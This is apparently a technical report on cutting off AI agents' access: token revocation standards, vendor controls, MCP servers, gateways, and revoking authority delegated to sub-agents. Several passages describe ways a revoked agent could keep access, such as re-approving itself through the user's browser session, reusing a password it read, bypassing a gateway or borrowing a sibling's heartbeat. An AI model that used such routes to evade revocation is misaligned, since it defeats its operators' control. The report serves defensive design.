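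The server returns a 204 code when it has accepted the request and begun revocation. According to the draft, some tokens may still be valid at that point. A caller can arrange to receive a "session revoked" event when revocation is complete, if the authorization server supports Shared Signals and offers this option. An incident tool that treated the 204 as proof that revocation is complete would report a shorter cut-off time than the true one.

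One clear advantage of the proposal for AI agents is that an agent's access stays closed until a person approves it again, because an unattended agent usually cannot log in as its user.

It is also blunt, because the request names a user. If the purchasing agent works under the manager's grant, revoking its tokens this way also revokes those of her calendar, her phone and everything else she has connected to that server. The firm could avoid this by giving the agent its own account that the server treated as a user, though Parecki does not discuss agents. Attackers would also want the power to log out whole departments, so the draft recommends that each caller's credential allow only revocation, and only for that caller's own users.

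The February 2026 version was due to expire on 29 August. Internet-Drafts are not binding, so a firm would have to ask each provider whether it offers such an endpoint.

### The NIST guidance of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, produced with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps defend government networks. The report, NIST IR 8587, is for federal agencies and their cloud providers, though NIST says others can use it too. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidance is voluntary, applies to AI agents and recommends that tokens remain valid for at most an hour.

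A one-hour standard is lenient for an agent, because a firm could follow it exactly and still have an agent sending mail for most of an hour after somebody revoked its grant. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines acknowledge that revocation across a whole system is not always possible when resource servers check tokens without a central service.

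Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) explains that cloud providers have to protect signing keys, issue tokens securely and offer security settings, while customers have to use those settings and review permissions. Revoking access requires both. So the purchasing firm cannot leave revocation to the mail provider, and the provider has to give the firm a way to revoke access.

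NIST released a first draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), in December 2025 and received nearly 250 comments. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*, the final version focuses less on how to protect signing keys and more on the result to achieve. It also adds references to standards for revoking tokens and sharing security signals, as well as high-level considerations on AI.

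Help Net Security reports that organisations should protect AI agents' tokens like any others, but that NIST expects agents to need further standards for problems the guidelines leave out. The guidelines also deal mainly with self-contained signed tokens, so they largely don't cover the purchasing agent's API key for the language model or its database password.

### What providers' own controls leave in place

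In a March submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) argued that many of the risks of AI agents come from poor governance of trust, including "weak revocation paths", rather than from faults in token formats or encryption. Providers' documentation gives this some support, because their revocation controls work as described but each one blocks only some of the ways to gain access.

Okta sells a product for managing AI agents that includes what it calls a kill switch. As of June 2026, an administrator had to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server associated with it. The agent could then get no new tokens, but its existing ones stayed valid until they expired unless the administrator also revoked them. Without that revocation, an agent with a fresh 60-minute token could keep working for almost an hour.

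Bad behaviour by the agent did not trigger the switch, though Okta said that automatic triggers were planned. It advised customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. The third part of the procedure, disabling the authorization server, would also stop any other applications that get their tokens from it.

GitHub, where developers store and share code, had the opposite problem of revoking too much, because its emergency controls acted on all of a user's credentials at once. In August 2026 it introduced revocation by type, described in *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*. Administrators can now delete all of one person's personal access tokens, for example, but keep her SSH keys, a separate kind of login credential. They can also withdraw only the authorisation that lets a credential work with the firm's central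 login, and an audit log records their actions.

This helps if the agent and its user use different types of credential. If both use personal access tokens, the bulk action cannot revoke only the agent's. The administrator would have to find the agent's token, which depends on someone having recorded which one it was.

Buildkite runs a service that builds and tests software automatically. Its administrators can now revoke OAuth access for a whole organisation without contacting the company's support staff. The work runs in the background, so confirming the action does not mean that it is complete. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists what the action leaves alone:

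- personal API access tokens
- agent tokens
- browser sessions
- OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token
- access to other organisations
- any new authorisation that a user grants after the administrator confirms the action

The last exception can undo the revocation. If an employee sees that her AI assistant has stopped working and approves it again, the assistant regains access, which Buildkite treats as legitimate. An agent that controls its user's browser might even be able to give the approval itself, since her browser session stays active. Before revoking the tokens, the firm should therefore tell staff not to reconnect the agent, or block it by some other means.

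An administrator of Elastic's search and data analysis software can revoke a single connection, meaning one user's authorised session, and the user can then reconnect at any time. The administrator can also revoke the client, meaning the registered application and all its connections, after which nobody can connect through that client again. Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* describes both actions as immediate, but adds that after a client is revoked, the existing tokens stop working "at the next validation". How long that takes depends on how often the software validates the tokens.

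Elastic also warns that removing a user from the firm's identity provider does not revoke her connections, and that administrators must revoke them by hand when she leaves. Many firms would assume the opposite, since they have a central login largely so that they can shut off a departing employee everywhere. If the purchasing manager left and the administrator removed her from the identity provider, an agent she had connected to Elastic could keep reading the firm's data under her authority.

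## Disconnecting an agent from tools reached through the Model Context Protocol

The purchasing agent reaches the firm's accounts and its stock database through MCP servers, each with its own login to the system behind it. To disconnect the agent, an administrator therefore has to deal with at least two credentials, often from different issuers.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose the agent needs to look up how much of the spare-parts budget is left. The model outputs the name of a tool, such as "get_budget", and the arguments. The MCP client in the AI application puts these into a web request, attaches its access token for the accounts MCP server and sends it. The MCP server checks the token, then sends its own request to the accounts system with a different credential. The accounts system returns the figure, and the MCP server passes it back to the application, which adds it to the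 text the model reads next.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that an MCP server must accept only tokens meant for that server and must not forward the client's token to the system behind it. If that system uses OAuth, the MCP server gets a separate token from the system's authorization server. This prevents a token for one service from working at another, but revoking the agent's token does not revoke the MCP server's token. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this arrangement on 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested.

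An administrator can cut the path in three places.

| Where the administrator cuts | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| The connection in the AI application | This application's calls to the MCP server | The token, in any program that has a copy, and the server's login to the accounts |
| The agent's grant and token for the MCP server | The agent's calls, at once or when its access token expires | The server's other users, its login to the accounts, and any job it runs with that login |
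| The MCP server's credential for the accounts | Every tool that needs the accounts | The agent's connection, and any tool on the server that does not need the accounts |

Removing the connection is quick but weak, because it changes only a setting in the application. A user can add the server again, and an agent that can edit settings files might too. Revoking the server's own credential protects the accounts best, but if the server uses one login for everybody, everyone else who uses the server also loses its tools. The best way to cut off a single agent is usually to revoke that agent's token for the server.

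When an MCP server rejects a token, it returns the HTTP status code 401. This reply also starts a new authorization, because it directs the client to the authorization server. The application may then open a browser window and ask the user to approve the connection. A colleague who clicks "approve" would restore the access that a manager had just revoked.

### The rules of July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision of the MCP specification was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). The revision makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with MCP and still accept requests from anyone. Remote servers that require authorization should use OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth framework. Local servers should instead use credentials from their environment.

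MCP began in November 2024 as a way to connect tools on the user's own machine, and had no authorization requirement for remote servers. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1. That June, Model Context Protocol (2025) published rules that made authorization optional and specified only that remote servers with authorization "should" follow the OAuth procedure, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that OAuth has been mandatory since March seems too strong.

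The July revision also changed how clients register. Before an application can request a token, it needs a client ID to identify it to the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lists three ways to get one. An administrator can register the application in advance. The application can use as its ID the web address of a Client ID Metadata Document, in which its maker publishes its name and other details. Or it can register itself automatically through Dynamic Client Registration, which the revision deprecates. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so administrators will encounter all three methods for some time.

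Identifying applications by metadata documents instead of letting them register themselves helps a little with revocation. An application that registers itself can register again after someone blocks its ID. With a metadata document, the authorization server can refuse the document's web address, or everything from that domain. But the address identifies the application, not the agent, so the block affects everyone who uses that application with that server. A malicious program on the user's machine may also be able to evade the block by impersonating an approved application.

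Some authorization servers don't check client IDs properly. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in automatic registration on 96.6% of the 119 servers. One of these flaws is accepting an ID that nobody has registered, and deleting the agent's registration on a server that does this would achieve little.

The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules do not require revocation. The protocol's list of the standards they build on includes neither OAuth's revocation standard nor its standard for looking up tokens. An MCP server must reject invalid tokens, but the rules set no deadline for it to learn that a token has become invalid. Authorization servers "should" issue short-lived access tokens, but the rules set no maximum lifetime. When a public client (a program that cannot keep a secret, such as a desktop application) uses a refresh token, the authorization server must replace it. This limits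 what a thief can do with an old refresh token, but it does not disconnect the agent, which receives the new one.

Two servers can both follow the MCP specification, yet one may refuse a revoked agent within a second while the other serves it for another hour. A firm therefore has to ask each server's operator how long tokens last, how the server checks them, where an administrator can revoke them, and whether revoking them also makes the server give up its own token for the system behind it.

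### How many public servers have a credential to revoke

The best available count of live MCP servers on the internet comes from Zhou and colleagues. They searched for signs of MCP on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

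| Authentication | Servers | Share | How to cut off one agent at the MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% | No credential to revoke |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | Delete the key, if the agent has its own |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | Revoke the agent's grant |

The operator of an open server would have to restrict network access, add authentication or shut the server down. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a customer database that a company had meant for internal use, and anyone who connected to it could retrieve more than 5,000 records.

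These are counts of network addresses, so a service that runs on several addresses counts several times. When Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates and another 32 that needed no authentication. The true shares could therefore differ by several percentage points. The scan also missed servers inside company networks, where many purchasing agents would presumably work.

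In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, gathered candidate servers in July from eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them, of which 91.8% lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so these servers were not necessarily open. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The remaining gap may come from the choice of servers, because an outsider can test an open server more easily than a closed one.

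Of 464 public MCP servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so an inventory of remote servers can go out of date within a week. A server that has vanished from its address may also have left behind a credential that still works on the system it used.

### Ending access when there are no sessions

Before July, a remote MCP server could give a client a session ID to send with each later request, and the client could end the session with an HTTP DELETE request. The new revision of the protocol has no sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that supports only this revision should answer a DELETE with the code 405, "Method Not Allowed", and ignore any session ID. An old incident script that sends a DELETE would therefore have no session to end on such a server, and the firm should make sure the script reports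 the 405 as a failure.

Ending a session did not revoke the token, so the client could use it to open a new session. Losing the ability to end sessions therefore matters less than it may seem. An administrator still has to get the server to refuse the token.

An operator who blocks an agent has to store the block somewhere that every copy of the server checks, such as a shared list or the authorization server. Any copy of a server can now handle any request, so operators can spread traffic evenly over several copies without shared storage. If the accounts MCP server runs as four copies and the operator blocks the agent in the memory of only one, three out of four of the agent's requests would still succeed.

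Servers can still keep information between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that they do so with handles, identifiers that the model passes back as ordinary arguments. The accounts server might give the agent a handle for a half-finished invoice. The handle appears in the conversation, so a sub-agent given a copy also has the handle. If the server accepts a handle from anyone with a valid token, the sub-agent could finish the invoice after the firm has revoked the purchasing agent's token. The server should therefore check that the handle belongs to whoever presents it.

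A client can also open a long-lived stream to receive notices, for example when a document changes. The client presents its token when it opens the stream. A server that checks the token only then might keep sending notices after the revocation, so the operator should close these streams too. Closing the response stream of a single tool call cancels only that call, and the server should then stop working on it as soon as practical.

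Disconnecting an agent does not erase what it has already fetched. The July revision lets clients store tool lists and documents for a period the server suggests, so the agent may still be able to read a stored document, such as a budget, or see the name of a tool it can no longer use.

### Local servers and the credentials in their environment

An AI application starts a local MCP server as a program on the same machine. According to Padilla, the server runs under the user's identity and has access to the user's files and environment variables, the values a program receives when it starts. These values often include passwords and keys. Nobody can reach the server over the network, which protects it from outsiders but also prevents an administrator from cutting it off there.

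Deleting the database password from the settings file is not enough. An MCP server that is already running keeps the password it received at startup, and the database still accepts that password from anyone who has it. If the agent can read files or run commands as the user, it may have read the password and be able to log in to the database without the MCP server.

The reliable way to disconnect the agent is to revoke access in the system behind the server. If that system is a database, its administrator can disable the account the server uses or change its password, and should then end the account's open connections, because many databases check the password only at login. Stopping the local server and removing it from the application's settings prevents a restart, but should come after access is revoked.

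### What a central gateway can cut

To avoid repeating this work for every server, a firm can route its agents' tool calls through a gateway, which checks each call against the firm's rules and forwards only the permitted ones. An administrator can then block an agent, a server or a single tool at the gateway. The block can take effect on the next call, even if the agent's token for the server is still valid.

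The July revision makes gateways easier to build. Remote requests must now name the tool in a header, a short field in front of the message, so the gateway need not read the message. The purchasing firm could block only the tool that enters invoices and let its agent keep reading budgets. A server on the new revision must reject a request if the header and the message name different tools. Servers on older revisions don't have to check this, so an agent could name a permitted tool in the header and call a forbidden one in the message. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, gateways that rely on these headers should therefore reject requests that use an older revision.

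*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) proposes rules for a gateway that require a key's revocation to take effect immediately on all endpoints. The gateway logs every refusal with a reason. It builds the list of tools from the agent's current permissions, so a tool disappears from the list when the agent loses the right to use it. Immediate revocation is a requirement, not a measured result, and a gateway that runs on several machines would still have to pass the revocation to all of them.

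The gateway design assumes that outsiders can reach the application only through the gateway and that the agent cannot reach the database behind it, but a firm has to enforce these conditions itself. The traffic of a local MCP server on an employee's laptop does not pass through the gateway. An agent can also bypass the gateway by connecting directly to a remote server with an older token, or by using the accounts system's website in a browser. To close these routes, the firm can configure its remote servers to accept connections only from the gateway, and keep the credentials in the gateway so that the agent never holds them.

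The better the firm does this, the more it depends on the gateway. If the gateway breaks down, every agent loses its tools at once. If the firm has set it to allow calls when it cannot read its rules, such a fault restores access for agents that an administrator has blocked. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use all the credentials in it. Zhu and colleagues state that they offer no protection against a malicious administrator.

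### Enterprise-managed authorization

A firm can also control who gets tokens. In ordinary OAuth, an employee approves the connection between her AI application and an outside service, often without involving the firm's identity provider. Ngiam, who writes for MintMCP, which sells MCP management software, points out that the identity provider then cannot govern that approval. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional MCP extension, includes the identity provider in the approval. In June, Carleton (2026) announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that the extension was stable and that Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta were adopting it.

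The employee first logs in to the AI application through the identity provider. When the application needs to use an MCP server, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider, addressed to that server's authorization server. The identity provider issues the statement only if the request meets the firm's policy, which may require the employee to belong to a particular group. The application then exchanges the statement for an access token and uses the token to call the MCP server.

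An administrator can therefore stop an employee's applications from getting new statements for the servers that a group could use by removing the employee from that group once. The employee cannot undo this by clicking "approve", because the procedure has no such step. This closes the loophole that Buildkite's organisation-wide revocation leaves open.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes revocation at the identity provider as "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients". This seems to be true only of new tokens. In the specified procedure, the application contacts the identity provider before it gets an access token, then sends later calls straight to the MCP server. Atlassian, which supports the extension, also says that the service's own authorization server still controls access tokens. Unless the revocation reaches that server, the agent keeps its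 access until its token expires, or longer if the server also issues refresh tokens.

The control is also coarse because the policies in the official description apply to employees, groups and roles. Removing the purchasing manager from the accounts group would therefore disconnect the purchasing agent and all her other AI applications from the accounts. Giving the agent its own account would avoid this if the identity provider and the application support it.

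The extension is off by default. It works only if the identity provider, the AI application and the MCP server's authorization server all support it, and it does not cover fixed keys, open servers or local servers. If the identity provider fails, agents keep each connection until its access token expires. The administrator cannot change the policy at the identity provider during the failure.

### Disconnecting the purchasing agent

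At 10:00 the manager orders the agent disconnected from both MCP servers. The firm has no gateway. The agent's token for the accounts server expires at 10:45, and that server checks only the token's signature and expiry time. It also serves the finance department. The administrator proceeds as follows:

1. She revokes the agent's grant at the authorization server, so that it can get no new token. The old one still works for 45 minutes.
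2. She has the operator block the agent's identifier on every copy of the accounts server, which closes that gap.
3. She checks how the server logs in to the accounts system. If it holds a separate token for the agent, she revokes it there. If it uses one login for everybody, she leaves it alone so that the finance department can keep working.
4. She removes the connection from the agent's application and tells staff not to approve it again.
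5. She sends a harmless budget query with the old token and expects a 401.

If the operator cannot block a single agent, the administrator has to either let the agent keep its access for 45 more minutes or interrupt service for the finance department. Waiting may be reasonable for an agent that only reads budgets, but this one can also enter invoices, so a short interruption is probably better.

The stock database needs different steps because its local server uses a password from a file, so there is no token to revoke. The database administrator changes the password and ends the open connections. Someone then stops the local server and removes it from the application's settings. If the colleague's stock report uses the same password, it will stop working until she gets a new one.

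The nightly job may also use that password, since it has to read stock levels before it reorders parts. If so, the database will record a failed login at about 02:10 the next morning, and the firm may learn from it that the job was missing from its inventory. However, if the job is written to reorder whenever it cannot read the stock level, it could place an order after the failed login. Before the night begins, the firm should therefore search for programs that use the password.

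## Revoking authority passed on to other agents

The purchasing agent's sub-agent collects quotes using its own token. If the firm revokes the purchasing agent's token, the sub-agent may keep its access, depending on how it got its token and whether any system recorded where that token came from.

### How a sub-agent gets its token

The purchasing agent could give the sub-agent a copy of its own token. Revoking that token would stop both agents, but until then the sub-agent would have all of the purchasing agent's permissions, and nobody could tell from the logs which of the two had acted. Token exchange avoids both problems. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it as an OAuth procedure in which a program trades one token for another at the authorization server.

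The request contains a subject token, which identifies the party the program is asking for, here the purchasing manager. It may also contain an actor token, which identifies the party that will do the work, here the sub-agent. The program can specify the permissions it needs and the service where it wants to use the new token. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and issues a new token, which can be narrower than the old one. For example, the purchasing agent might be able to read and send mail, while its sub-agent can only send it.

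The new token can also record the chain of delegation, with the sub-agent as the current actor and the purchasing agent as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues rule out using this chain for revocation. Earlier actors are listed for information only, and a service must ignore them when deciding whether to accept the token. A mail server that has blocked the purchasing agent therefore must not refuse the sub-agent's token just because the purchasing agent appears in the chain.

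Revoking the first token doesn't necessarily affect the second, because the exchange is a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between them. An authorization server may also revoke the tokens derived from a revoked one, but the standard leaves this to each implementation. Suppose the sub-agent obtained a 60-minute token at 9:55 and the manager revokes the purchasing agent's token at 10:00. If the server doesn't also revoke the sub-agent's token, the sub-agent can keep working until 10:55. It could continue for much longer with a refresh token. Servers typically don't issue one in an exchange, but they may for a program that needs access after the original credential is no longer valid.

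### Recording parents and children

Unlike token exchange, Vault, HashiCorp's product for storing and issuing credentials, links tokens to each other. When a program uses one Vault token to create another, Vault records the first as the parent. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, revoking a token also revokes every token below it. HashiCorp also says that child tokens expire when their parent does, whatever their own lifetimes. An administrator therefore only has to find the top token to revoke the whole tree.

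However, the tree may not include every sub-agent. A sub-agent that logs in to Vault by some other method gets a token without a parent, so revoking the purchasing agent's token does not revoke it. Vault also has a command that revokes a token but leaves its children working as orphans. VIMC's *Vault Tokens*, the documentation for a Vault software library, describes this command as restricted to highly privileged users. It is useful when a firm replaces a faulty coordinator and wants its workers to finish, but an administrator who chose it by mistake during an incident would leave every sub-agent with access.

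### Two managers and one shared agent

A tree allows each agent only one parent, and agents that serve several people don't fit. Suppose the firm's purchasing manager and workshop manager have both authorised the same quote agent, which in turn has authorised a translation agent to write to foreign suppliers. Each arrow below is a grant:

- firm → purchasing manager → quote agent
- firm → workshop manager → quote agent
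- quote agent → translation agent

The purchasing manager now withdraws her grant. If the firm also deletes all authority passed on from it, both agents stop, and the workshop loses a service that its manager did not choose to end.

Leaving the quote agent alone is risky too. The purchasing manager may have let it read the equipment budget, while the workshop manager only let it ask for prices. If the agent's token combines the two permissions and nobody replaces the token, the agent can still read the budget after the purchasing manager withdraws her permission.

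The firm can resolve this by drawing a separate graph for each permission. In the graph for the budget, only the purchasing manager's arrow leads to the quote agent, so the agent loses that permission. In the graph for price requests, the workshop manager's arrow remains. The authorization server then has to issue a narrower token and make sure services refuse the old one.

Database designers faced the same problem long before AI agents. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the ways of revoking a delegated permission by three binary choices, which gives eight schemes.

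| Choice | Options | What it decides in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: only the direct recipient loses the permission. Global: everyone who received it from that recipient loses it too. | Whether the translation agent also stops |
| Dominance | Weak: grants from other people stay. Strong: the revoker also overrides grants by people whose authority depends on hers. | Whether the workshop manager's grant survives. The firm could override it, but the purchasing manager could not. |
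| Resilience | Delete: the grant disappears, and someone can issue a new one. Negative: a standing prohibition overrides new grants until someone lifts it. | Whether a colleague can authorise the agent again the next day |

The right revocation scheme depends on why the permission is being withdrawn. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, contrast an employee who moves to another post with a user who has abused his rights. The permissions the employee granted to others should stay in place, but those granted by the abusive user should be revoked. Similarly, a firm that replaces its purchasing agent with a newer version can leave the old agent's sub-agents running. But if the agent has been following a scammer's instructions, it may have passed those instructions on to its sub-agents, so they should be stopped too.

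Cramer and Casini also found faults in the classification. In one example, A has authorised both B and C. B is about to authorise C as well, and A is about to perform a strong, global deletion of B's rights. C keeps its access if A acts first but loses it if B does, even though A never meant to withdraw its own grant to C. Such timing problems are probably more likely with agents, which can delegate within seconds. The combination of weak and negative revocation is also contradictory, because a weak revocation leaves other people's grants alone and a negative one overrides them.

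### Revoking one grant at a time with VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should lose access when someone withdraws a single grant. Their rule is roughly Hagström's weak, global deletion. They assume that one valid chain of grants from a trusted starting point is enough to authorise an agent. If G is the graph of all grants and e is the withdrawn one, the set of agents that should lose authority is

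T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents reachable from a trusted starting point by following the arrows, and G − e is the same graph without the withdrawn grant. An agent belongs to T(e) exactly when every chain leading to it used e. For price requests in the example, T(e) is empty. Finding T(e) requires two passes through the graph, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

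Liu and colleagues set five requirements for a revocation system:

1. The order names the withdrawn grant, not a whole credential, agent or subtree.
2. An agent with another valid chain stays active.
3. An agent that has lost every chain loses its authority, even if another company runs it.
4. A service can check the result from signed evidence it already holds, without asking a central authority.
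5. When several grants are withdrawn together, the system computes their joint effect.

The last requirement matters because results that are correct for each grant alone can be wrong when combined. Suppose both managers withdraw their grants to the quote agent at the same moment. Each withdrawal alone leaves the other manager's grant in place, so a system that handles them separately lets the agent continue without anyone's permission. In tests on random graphs, with nearly 40,000 sets of two to four withdrawn grants, handling withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. A system can also avoid the error by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

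To meet the fourth requirement, the company that runs the parent agent signs each grant, and the company that runs the child signs a list of all the grants the child has accepted. A revocation announcement must include one intact chain of grants for every agent that keeps its authority. It must also include the signed list for every agent that loses authority, so that nobody can cut off a legitimate agent by leaving out one of the agents that granted it authority. In the tests, the check rejected all 260 announcements with such an omission.

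In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems. They then withdrew grants and compared VERA with four other methods. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another supporter, VERA kept the agent active every time. Deleting the whole subtree and revoking all of the agent's authority, whoever had granted it, both stopped the agent every time. Over 1,960 withdrawals, VERA always gave exactly the right result. Rechecking credentials against the complete graph did too, but the checking service would have to hold the whole graph. Deleting the subtree was right in 35.7% of cases, and following grants only within one company was right in 49.0%. Following grants within one company missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed a company boundary.

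The score of 320 to 0 follows from the definitions and would have been the same in any workflow. How often agents share supporters in practice is more informative, but the evidence on this is weaker. Agents with several parents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations, but Liu and colleagues designed these workflows themselves. They also found such agents in 31 of 47 graphs extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications, but those graphs show how control passes between components, which is only a rough guide to who authorised whom.

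VERA does not cover an agent that needs approval from both managers, or from two out of three. It also leaves out how the revocation reaches each service, so it can identify which agents should stop but cannot put a limit on how long they continue.

A firm can also cut off everything first and then restore what should have survived. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose this for agents that rewrite or copy themselves. Revoking an ancestor disables every descendant that depends on it, including any that were offline at the time. A descendant may continue only under a new grant from a source that does not derive from the revoked ancestor. Restoring an old version of an agent does not restore its old authority. Their model gives each agent a single parent, so it doesn't cover the shared quote agent, but revoking first and restoring afterward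 would work there too. The workshop would have to wait until its manager approved the agent again. That delay seems reasonable if someone suspects abuse, but unnecessary if the purchasing manager has simply found a better tool.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Vault's trees and VERA's graphs identify the agents to cut off, but the decision still has to reach every service that accepts their credentials. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a scheme in which no such message is necessary. A sub-agent's credential works only together with a recent signed message from its parent, called a heartbeat. It works as follows:

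1. The parent creates the sub-agent's key and a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key. Services store the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
2. At regular intervals the parent signs the number of the current time interval and sends this heartbeat to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with the latest heartbeat and sends both back.
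4. The service works out the heartbeat's age from its own clock. It also checks the parent's signature, the sub-agent's signature and the tie between the credential and this parent.

The service can do all of this without a network connection to any issuer. Once an operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop and the last one soon becomes too old. Deochake proves a limit on how long this takes:

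W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

- W_z is the "zombie window", the longest time after the parent's revocation during which a service still accepts a descendant's credential.
- W_max is the maximum heartbeat age that the service is set to accept.
- Δ_h is the interval between heartbeats.
- ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's.

With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and clocks that agree to within a second, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. The sum includes the interval Δ_h because the service counts age in whole intervals. Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and the operator stops the parent a moment later. The service accepts heartbeats up to three intervals old, and this one becomes four intervals old at 10:00:40. If the service's clock is a second slow, the service accepts the sub-agent until 10:00:41.

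A sub-agent may have sub-agents of its own and can keep signing heartbeats for them after its parent has stopped. The service therefore has to check the signatures at every level up to the top, which takes longer in deeper hierarchies. Deochake tested four levels with 49 agents: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After he stopped the top agent, the service refused all 48 others, the last after 16.0 seconds, against a limit of 20. In a smaller test with three levels, the service took 8.16 seconds to refuse, against a limit of 8. Deochake counts this as a pass and does not explain the excess, which is small enough that it could be a measurement delay.

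Another test compared the scheme with OAuth. Five workers, run by the language model GPT-4o-mini, were making tool calls continuously when Deochake stopped the agent that directed them. With one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed, and their tokens had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In a further test, a worker followed an instruction to ignore all authentication errors and kept trying, but the service refused all ten of its calls.

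Deochake says that heartbeats make the window 90 times shorter, cutting it from 3,600 seconds to 40. This assumes that nobody revokes the OAuth tokens and that services accept them until they expire. If the tokens lasted five minutes, the window would be 7.5 times shorter. A service that looks up every token can refuse a revoked one almost at once, which is faster than with heartbeats. Deochake objects that these lookups fail when the network does and that services then accept the token anyway, but a service can be set to refuse it. The real advantage of heartbeats is that a service cut off from the issuer can still tell a revoked agent from an authorised one.

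The guarantee holds only if every service has the parent's public key beforehand and carries out the check, so the scheme would not stop a revoked agent from using a supplier's ordinary web shop. A service whose clock runs 30 seconds slow may accept a revoked agent for 70 seconds. An attacker who steals the parent's heartbeat key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake wants the key kept in protected hardware. Someone must also notice when the parent misbehaves and stop it, because it keeps sending heartbeats as long as it is running.

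Cutting off one sub-agent among many is harder than Deochake suggests. He proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but the heartbeat is identical for all sub-agents. If another sub-agent passes it a copy, the excluded sub-agent can use the copy with its own key and keep operating. One of his suggested delivery methods has agents forward heartbeats to each other.

The drawback of the scheme is that a parent's outage also stops its descendants. Heartbeats stop both when an operator revokes the parent and when its server crashes, and services respond the same way in either case. With the settings above, every healthy sub-agent loses access after at most about 40 seconds without a heartbeat, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Occasional lost messages do little harm, unlike a crash, which stops all the heartbeats at once. In his simulation, services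 wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests when the network lost a tenth of all heartbeats at random.

The firm can add a grace period, but this lengthens the zombie window by the same amount. Three extra intervals of 10 seconds would raise the limit from 41 to 71 seconds. The parent can also sign heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but a revoked sub-agent could then keep working until it had used them up. A long grace period makes sense for the quote agent, because a minute of extra access would probably do little harm, but an agent that can make payments should have a short one.

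### What the record must keep

An access list that is correct today can still lead to a wrong decision after the next revocation. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of an example in which an organisation has authorised agent 1, agent 1 has authorised agent 2, and agent 2 is due to export some data. In the second version, the organisation has also authorised agent 2 directly. Both agents have access in both versions, so their access lists are the same. But when the organisation withdraws its grant to agent 1, the export must be refused in the first version and allowed in the second.

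Choi and colleagues derive from this that two histories may lead to the same record only if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. If nobody could revoke a permission, the record would need only one bit per agent, showing whether the agent has it. With revocation, a system of N agents needs about N² bits for each permission, because each agent could have received it from any other agent or from the organisation, and any of these grants may later be the only one left.

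For 100 agents this is 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, so an ordinary database can easily store the record. A firm could shrink it by allowing each agent only one grantor, but then the quote agent could no longer serve two managers independently.

Keeping such a record is harder for a language model. Choi and colleagues tested models on pairs of cases that had the same current permissions and the same later revocation but opposite correct answers. They counted a pair as solved only if a model got both cases right. Four open-weight models (models whose trained weights anyone can download) received an automatic extract of the events, at most 256 tokens long. Three solved none of the 16 pairs, and the fourth solved two. When the prompt also contained the correct decision from a trusted source, each model solved 15 or 16.

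The poor scores are weak evidence of how well the models reason, because the extracts often left out relevant facts. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with the extracts. The two extracts in each of those pairs were identical, so no model could have used them to tell the cases apart.

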